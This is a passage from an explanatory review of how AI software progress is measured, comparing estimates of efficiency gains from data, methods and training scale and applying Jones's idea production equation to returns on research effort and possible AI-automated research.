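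Laboratories often cannot adjust their spending freely, although the argument also assumes they can. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that about 70% of the company's large infrastructure deals, by value, could not be canceled. Anthropic has to pay for that compute even if the money would now be better spent on more researchers or better data. Laboratories may also buy less data than its usefulness would justify because contractors are difficult to manage.

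Some of the most valuable inputs, such as the FineWeb dataset and the Transformer, cost a laboratory almost nothing because someone else paid to develop them. The laboratory's accounts include only the compute and the wages of the people who combined these inputs.

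## How much of the measured progress came from data, methods and scale?

Budgets are a poor guide to how much each input has contributed, so researchers have tried to estimate the contributions from the models that laboratories release. Most start by estimating the yearly rate of software progress. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third in a year, software has improved threefold. Central estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much of this progress comes from better data, how much from better methods, and how much is a by-product of larger training runs.

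### The cheapest model at a given level

The simplest approach is to choose a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and measure how fast the compute needed falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) does this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a line at each of twelve levels on the index. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average across levels, using weights Scher chose.

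These lines depend on very few models, so their slopes vary enormously. At an index score of 20, the line through eight record-setting models over 28 months falls 8.6-fold a year. At a score of 45, the line through six models released within seven months falls nearly 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

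The measured rate of progress depends on the chosen performance level in other fields too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold reduction each year. At 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, roughly a 250,000-fold reduction each year.

Scher's method measures how quickly other developers catch up with a result, and they may catch up faster than the frontier advances. A follower can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a shortcut called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the older model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

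The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. A commenter on Scher's essay argued that two such models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. Scher also acknowledged that the analysis leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates. Some of them may have reached a level earlier with less compute, in which case including them would make the measured fall less steep. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

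### Fitting a formula to many models

A statistical model can use every result, including those of models that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training data and losses on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, left out the constant E, and let the two remaining penalties shrink with time:

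L = (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−at) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which the penalties shrink when model size and data stay the same. Dividing b by β gives the growth rate of "effective data", meaning the text that the old recipe would have needed for the same improvement. Dividing a by α gives the growth rate of effective model size. Compute is proportional to size times data, so the sum of the two rates is the growth rate of effective compute. On this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year.

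This estimate is still widely used. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study for their figure of roughly two- to sixfold a year. But the formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods and data at any given time, and Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the formula attributes part of the methods' effect to the text, and the estimate of progress is too low. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate by using more text, the extra text seems to do little, and the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

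Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, β, which measures how strongly loss responds to more text, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is b divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would turn a threefold yearly gain into a gain of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45% a year, the formula gave estimates from 16.5% to 93% as the correlation between hidden quality and data varied from 0.5 to −0.5.

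Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, partly avoided this problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this formula, b measures the quality of the software. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation show the effect of compute alone. This effect, k, averaged 0.168 over three generations. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate depends heavily on k. It is fourfold using only Llama 2 and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1, where compute seemed to help less.

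| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula fitted to losses | About 3× | 1.5× to 64×, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Formula fitted to combined test scores | About 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Direct comparison of models | About 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level | 16× median, 60× weighted | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
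| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement from all the evidence | About 10× | 2× to 50× |

Like Scher's estimates, Ho's figure of 10 is meant to include post-training, although there is little public data on how much compute that takes. It is a personal best guess that Ho says could change from day to day. One comparison suggests a lower rate, with a gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with the same amount of training compute.

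If software efficiency has really improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, since it appeared almost six years later. But both models are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain a gain that large. Better data might explain much of it, and so might methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

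### The case for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He thinks only a few recent changes in method had a massive effect, chiefly mid-training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and both depend on suitable data. He considers others, such as the Muon optimiser, minor.

Millidge's main example compares two open model families, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Their architecture and training setup are nearly the same, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks in the usual tests. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A pupil who has practised for an exam for years will do better than an equally gifted one who has not.

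Millidge also explains why the effect of data is easy to miss. GPT-4 had both more compute and better data than GPT-3. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen a model of GPT-4's size trained on data of the same quality as GPT-3's, so observers tend to credit the whole improvement to scale or methods.

Millidge says he is arguing mostly from experience. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 also doesn't separate the effect of better text from that of more text, which would count as compute. He proposed a cleaner test that would train old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

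### Crossing recipes with text

Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in 2026. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the team behind Olmo 3. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, the strictly filtered web text that Wang and colleagues built.

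Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they searched for the best balance of model size and amount of text, and they tuned the learning rate so that old recipes wouldn't lose because of bad settings. Every model used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and read passages of the same length. Loss is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They calculated efficiency gains by finding how little compute a newer recipe or text collection needed to match the score of the 2019 one.

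At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Newer datasets and recipes were not always better. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, performed worse than OpenWebText, probably because that material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, performed better than GPT-2's at the smaller compute budgets but worse at the largest.

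Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A model with a fixed effect for each recipe and each text collection explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes random noise, as they trained each combination only once. They concluded that gains from recipes and gains from text are mostly independent, so a new recipe helps about as much with old text as with new.

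But gains that add up in test scores may not multiply when converted to compute. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives about 44-fold. When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with those of 2025, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is nearly two-thirds less than the product. This could happen if the same rise in score takes a different multiple of compute at different points on the curve.

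The experiment is the most direct evidence that data mattered more than recipes, but it covers only a small part of AI development. Its largest training run used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The ratio of data gains to recipe gains could change at larger scales, because strict filtering helps large models less and some recipe changes help only with long passages or large networks. The tests also favour recent text. Wang's team selected Ultra-FineWeb's text partly by its effect on similar tests, so some of the twelvefold gain may come from a closer match to the tests, as in Millidge's comparison.

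Patel and Han also left out post-training and data newly written by experts or models. Most of their collections are different selections from the same web crawl. Their result therefore measures the gain from better curation of existing text, but does not test the expert tasks and synthetic examples that are a large part of Millidge's case.

Costs give a rougher comparison. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less than OpenAI spent in 2019. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, code that makes fuller use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, but they fit the view that data was the largest single factor at small scale,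 though not the only important one.

### Gains that grow with scale

Better methods can also appear to keep improving after researchers have stopped changing them. Suppose a laboratory adopts a design that is ten times as efficient as the old one in small training runs and a hundred times as efficient in large ones. When the laboratory moves from small runs to large ones, measured software progress rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, even though the design is the same.

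Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most measured progress in pretraining happened in this way. They compared a modern Transformer with the older LSTM design in models of up to 29 million parameters. In the first version of their paper, the source of the figures given earlier, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose thirtyfold. A revised version gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold.

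The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its loss falls faster. In the revised version, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two, which is proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

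The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which are greater in larger runs, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

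Most other changes made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer and put back four features of the 2017 design, including its activation function and its way of encoding word order. Tests of one feature at a time suggested that the newer versions together should give a 3.55-fold gain, but restoring all the old features at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. The researchers compare restoring a single old feature to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it.

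These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The first version of the paper extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP, where the total gain exceeded 20,000-fold, but its experiments stopped five orders of magnitude below that. Over that range, small errors in the slopes greatly change the total. When the researchers changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total at the 2023 scale ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since little has been published on how to scale LSTMs. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is much more reliable than any particular figure for large models.

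Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's results to estimate how much more efficient methods would have become if training compute had stayed the same. With the actual growth in compute, methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, methods would have become only 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the Transformer.

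The effect of scale may be even larger than this suggests. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a twofold gain at any size, but Forethought cites two studies that found the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one putting it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### What each explanation leaves out

Data and scale look like competing explanations partly because researchers have measured different things, and the results from Gundlach's team and from Patel and Han could both be right. Gundlach's team measured loss on a fixed sample of web text and trained every model on the same collection, so their experiments could not detect a benefit from better data. Patel and Han used test scores, which respond strongly to training on relevant text, and their largest runs were too small to show how much a model's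 design helps at the frontier.

Better data probably doesn't explain the whole rate of progress. In the crossed experiment, curation was worth about 1.5-fold a year, far less than Ho's tenfold figure. Distillation and synthetic data could supply some of the rest, but Ho notes that several studies tried to exclude models that relied on them and still found very fast progress. Curation is also not the obvious reason for the steady fall in loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text from 2012 to 2023, because that period began well before laboratories used today's filters. The formula of Ho and colleagues (2024) can't settle whether curation caused the fall, because it does not distinguish better text from better use of the same text.

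Scale does not easily explain progress between models trained with similar amounts of compute. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are both Transformers and took similar compute to train, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growth in compute can explain why the newer model is much better. The Chinchilla rebalancing might explain part of the difference, and the rest is more likely to come from data and post-training. Scher's results are also hard to explain by scale, because a method that helps only in large training runs would not help a small model match an older, larger one. Ho adds that capabilities rose quickly in the year before his essay, although training compute grew little.

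Both sets of experiments give the least support to the traditional explanation, a steady supply of new methods. Yet in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the training text is fixed, contestants cut the text needed for a given loss almost fourteenfold in less than a year, far more than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for six years of published recipes. The contestants were tuning for one small model and one target, and some of their changes may not work at larger sizes. But the contrast suggests that a recipe chosen to represent its year can leave out much of what researchers already know how to do. Neither set of experiments covers the invention of reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimates brought about a tenfold gain on some mathematics and science tests.

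The main source of progress appears to have changed over time. From 2017 until about 2023, laboratories increased training compute quickly, and much of the measured gain came from using the Transformer at ever larger scales. Since then, data and post-training have probably contributed more, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In both periods, small improvements to architecture and optimisers seem to have added less than the label "algorithmic progress" suggests.

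### Why credit is hard to divide

Even perfect measurements would not always give each input a definite share of the progress. If the gains simply multiply, their logarithms add up, so each input's share can be calculated. But when inputs interact, the shares depend on which input is counted first.

In the crossed experiment, the share of progress credited to data depends heavily on which improvement comes first. This calculation assumes that both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and text. If data improves first, it brings a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe adds a further 1.25-fold, for a total of 15-fold. Data then gets 92% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe improves first, it brings a 3.7-fold gain and data adds about fourfold, so data gets 52%. Data accounts for at least half in either order, but the experiment gives no basis for choosing one figure between 52%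 and 92%.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of interaction, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help here only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) both start at 10, which makes C 100, and doubling both raises C to 400. If A doubles first, C stays at 100 until T doubles, so all the improvement seems to come from compute. If T doubles first, C rises to 200, and doubling A then raises it to 400, so each seems to account for one of the two doublings. The start and end values are the same in both cases, and neither way of dividing the credit is the right one.

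A common solution is to average over every possible order, which gives Shapley values. Using these, Ho and colleagues (2024) credited 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they don't predict what would happen if one input stopped growing. In the example from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms would get a quarter of the credit on a logarithmic scale, yet doubling them without more compute would achieve nothing.

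Estimates of software progress also depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which they assume a constant twofold advantage. The models are the same in both cases, so an estimate of software progress has little meaning without the older method and the amount of compute used for the comparison.

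## How can research effort be written into a model of progress?

To estimate how much faster software would improve if laboratories doubled their research staff, or how much slower if they stopped hiring, forecasters need an equation linking research effort to the rate of improvement. They can't get these estimates from a breakdown of past progress. They usually use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies.

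### The idea production equation

Applied to AI, Jones's equation is:

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency. It equals 1 in a reference year and reaches 3 when a given capability takes a third as much training compute. R is research effort, meaning researchers' labour and, in many recent models, the compute for their experiments. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts a constant in front of the right-hand side, but a suitable unit for R makes it equal to 1. The growth rate is continuous, so if S triples in a year, its growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10.

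The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate at that moment. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.6, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and a 2020 meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found it to be fairly strong.

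The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and a constant number of researchers can keep software efficiency growing exponentially indefinitely.

Software has grown at a roughly steady rate, as far as anyone can tell, and the equation shows what that requires. If the left-hand side is constant, the right-hand side must be constant too, so S^β has to grow exactly as fast as R^λ. When effort grows at a rate g_R and software at a rate g_S, R^λ grows at λ × g_R and S^β at β × g_S. Setting the two equal gives:

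g_S = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2 and effort grows by 20% a year, software grows by 40% a year. As long as β is above zero, steady progress needs steadily growing effort.

Definitions of r differ a little. Erdil and colleagues use λ/β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree under steady growth, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as yearly effort. They can differ when hiring stops, because cumulative effort keeps rising while yearly effort does not.

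The definition of S varies more. Some studies measure the compute needed for training, others the amount of training data or the time a program takes to run. Forethought also counts new capabilities, treating one as a doubling if it adds as much to an AI system's cognitive output as doubling its efficiency would. Different studies' estimates of r therefore do not always refer to the same quantity.

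### What happens if effort stops growing

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and software has been tripling every year. With S at 1 today, R must be 1.10 to produce that growth, and because r is 1, effort has been tripling every year as well. Now suppose the laboratories freeze effort at today's level. The growth rate becomes 1.10/S, which means that S rises by the same absolute amount each year:

S = 1 + 1.10t

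Here t is the number of years since the freeze. After three years, software is about 4.3 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 27 times on the old trend. The yearly gain shrinks from 110% in the first year to 52% in the second and 34% in the third. Researchers still add the same amount to S each year, but that amount is a shrinking share of the total.

For other values of β, multiplying both sides of Jones's equation by S^β and adding up the changes over time gives S^β = 1 + β × 1.10 × t. The results differ a good deal:

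| β | r, if λ is 1 | Software after three years of frozen effort | Yearly growth in effort needed to keep tripling software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.0× | 1.7× |
| 1 | 1 | 4.3× | 3× |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.8× | 9× |

The result of a hiring freeze depends on β alone, because λ matters only when effort changes. If λ and β are both 0.5, r is 1, as in the example above, but software improves sevenfold in three years instead of 4.3-fold. Past data usually provide much more information about r than about λ and β separately, but a forecaster who knew r exactly could still be badly wrong about a freeze.

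### If AI supplies the effort

If AI systems do all the research, r = 1 is the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. Suppose the hardware that runs them is fixed, and S now measures how much research they can do on it. Effort is then proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each software improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows down.

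Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month, starting with a single researcher. Each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many researchers run on the same hardware, and the first doubling takes two papers. If the next takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually end such a run, and r would fall as software approached them.

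Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. With λ at 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. These calculations leave out much of what full automation would change, including the need for experiments, but they show why researchers have worked so hard to find out whether r is above or below 1.

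### Estimates from other fields

Economists have estimated these parameters for much older kinds of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the growth of an output, such as crop yields, with the number of researchers working on it. They mostly estimated that number by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

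Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been stable or has slowed. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen 41-fold. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

If λ is 1, growth per researcher is proportional to S^(−β), where S is the field's productivity. So β equals the rate at which growth per researcher falls, divided by the growth rate of S. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for the whole economy, which implies an r of about 0.3. For corn yields, their estimates of β range from 4.5 to 7.2, depending on which research they count, so r is about 0.2 or less.

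Computer chips show that output per researcher can fall quickly even when returns to research are high. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, and keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth per researcher has fallen by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. But the density of chips grew by 35% a year, so β is only about 0.2 and r about 5. Each doubling of density made the next one only slightly harder, but density rose so fast that ideas for better chips quickly became harder to find.

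A constant β is also a simplification. In two areas of cancer research, output per researcher rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then started to fall. By one of two measures, cotton research became more productive over forty years.

### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, and record the number of tests and the gain in playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted playing strength into the computing time an older version would need to play equally well. They measured effort by the number of tests per day, and had 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

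The formula for steady growth, which divides one growth rate by the other, gives a high estimate of r. The engine's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so r would be 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation, allowing for random jumps, they got 0.83. The formula fails because it is valid only once software and effort have settled into steady growth. In the frozen-effort example above, software keeps improving while effort does not grow, so the formula would give an infinite r, although the true value is 1.

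For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each. They used the number of people publishing papers on the subject as the measure of effort:

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | Data for individual versions | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision (training compute) | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
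| Reinforcement learning (training data) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

One growth rate cannot determine three unknown numbers, so the researchers started with a wide range of plausible values for r, from about 0.03 to 38, and used the data to narrow it. The results depend partly on that starting range. Some of the inputs are also rough estimates. For example, the two-year doubling time for logic solvers combines the usual doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

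Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to Stockfish. That is reasonable given the quality of the data, but a chess engine is a small program with a single, easily measured goal. The number of tests is also arguably a better measure of experiment compute than of programmers' work.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For the first, they counted papers on language processing that used deep learning. The central estimate was above 1 and higher than for computer vision, and the 90% interval was also above 1.

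Ho and Whitfill's other estimate uses OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 (about 2.3-fold a year) and compute spending at 1.3 (about 3.7-fold). They weighted each rate by its share of the research budget, about two-thirds for compute, to get a growth rate of 1.15 for total effort. They took the rate of software progress to be 1.1 (threefold a year), and dividing this by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. Varying compute's share within the range they consider plausible keeps r between 0.93 and 0.99.

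The rate of software progress matters far more. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 22 months (90% interval). Their threefold figure is similar to the one in this calculation. With the same growth in effort, that interval would put r between 0.3 and 3.6.

### Who counts as a researcher?

All these estimates depend on how fast effort grew, and nobody has a good measure of that growth. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not work out whose research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

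AI research has the same problem. The Transformer uses residual connections, links that let a signal skip layers, an idea that owes much to work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out, and OpenAI's staff numbers leave out all academic research. Ho and Whitfill think effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, a broader count would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. For example, if total effort had grown at 0.6 instead of 1.15, r would be 1.8. But ideas from outside the large companies may be less useful because their inventors could not test them at full scale.

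OpenAI's staff numbers also leave out the contractors who write training tasks and rate answers. If laboratories expanded this contract work faster than their own staff, total effort grew faster than the staff numbers did, and the estimate of r is too high. Jones's equation has no separate term for data, so any progress that came from better data is also counted as a return to researchers.

The quality of researchers changes too. Erdil and colleagues point out that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and that the next person hired may be less productive than the average. If new recruits are less able than existing staff, headcount exaggerates the growth in effort and the estimate of r is too low. AI tools have the opposite effect, because headcount leaves out the productivity they add. Several researchers told Eth and Davidson that a coding assistant had roughly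 doubled their productivity when programming.

### Inputs that grew together

Even perfect measures of research effort might not be enough to determine its effect. In the American data, productivity and research effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would.

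They also tested whether λ could be zero, which would mean that the amount of research has no effect on productivity, and the data do not rule this out (p = 0.13). It would be odd to conclude that research is useless, but this test does not establish that more researchers brought more growth. For Stockfish, the evidence that more testing led to faster progress is stronger (p = 0.004).

Fast progress can also attract researchers as well as result from their work, because people put more effort into a field when it looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changed the amount of research for reasons unrelated to how promising the field looked. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in the case of Stockfish but did not find a convincing one.

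Another difficulty is that the equation describes the past, when effort in most fields grew by a few per cent a year. It puts no limit on how much work researchers can do at once. In the example with λ and β at 1, a millionfold increase in effort would make software more than eleven times as efficient within five minutes, before real researchers could finish their first experiments. Estimates of r from gradual growth may therefore be of little use for predicting the effect of a sudden jump in effort, even if they are right about the past.

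### Corrections for training scale and faster progress

In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised the most serious objection to the estimates for language models, arguing that the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from using methods such as the Transformer in larger training runs. According to Ho, existing models of progress either treat research effort as the only cause or add the compute used for experiments, and none includes growth in training compute.

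Forethought estimates that growth in training runs accounts for about half of the efficiency gain in pretraining methods between 2017 and 2025, on a logarithmic scale. If the same were true of progress at OpenAI, research would account for about half as much of that progress, and r would fall from 0.96 to about 0.5.

Eth and Davidson argue for an upward correction to r, because the usual figure of about threefold a year covers pretraining but leaves out gains from post-training, better prompting and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought estimates that these and other gains that multiply with better training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. That would put r between about 1 and 4.

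Ho agrees that threefold a year was too low, and writes that his own figure of tenfold should raise estimates of r several-fold. The formula for steady growth gives a smaller increase, about 2.1-fold, because it uses the logarithms of 10 and 3. With the OpenAI figures for effort, r would rise from 0.96 to 2.0.

Applying both corrections to the OpenAI estimate gives an r of about 1.0, but this figure is very uncertain. Ho's 80% range for software progress, 2- to 50-fold a year, would put the corrected r anywhere between 0.3 and 1.7. Halving the estimate may also be too large a correction, because it is based on pretraining methods alone, and Ho thinks that gains from better data may depend less on the size of training runs. And if progress sped up only recently, as post-training grew, then software and effort have not been growing steadily, and dividing their growth rates could mislead as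 badly as it did for Stockfish.

Forethought partly anticipated Ho's objection. It notes that growing hardware may have let researchers pick the easiest improvements at each new scale, which they could no longer do if hardware stopped growing. For that case, it lowers its best guess for r to between about 0.5 and 2. Forethought chose the size of these adjustments by judgement, and no experiment has measured them.

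Large training runs are hard to separate from research, partly because researchers need them to find out what works. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and check. A laboratory with little compute might therefore never have found them, however many researchers it employed.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistics on past progress would add little, and that experiments would help more. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improved a model. Another would test how well methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. They concede that testing methods at the scale of the largest models would take as much compute as training one, which few organisations outside the leading laboratories can afford.

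## Can more researchers make up for limited computing power?

Jones's equation has a single term for research effort, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a laboratory hired a thousand more researchers and bought no more chips, many of them would spend their time waiting for results. They could partly make up for the shortage of chips by planning experiments better and learning more from small ones. How much they could make up for it matters especially for forecasts in which AI systems do the research, because the number of AI workers could grow much faster than the supply of chips.

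### Combining labour and compute

Economists often combine two inputs using a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For AI research, it is:

R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute (the compute spent on testing ideas) and L is labour. K and L both equal 1 at today's levels, so R is 1 as well. The weight a is compute's importance at today's levels. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute raises research effort by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead:

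σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

They call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Three special cases show the range:

- Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1, σ infinite): R is a weighted sum of K and L, so enough researchers could replace compute entirely.
- Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0, σ = 1): R = Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ. Research is impossible without compute, but with any fixed amount of it, more labour can raise R without limit.
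- Strict complements (ρ approaches minus infinity, σ = 0): R equals the smaller of K and L, so extra labour achieves nothing unless compute grows too.

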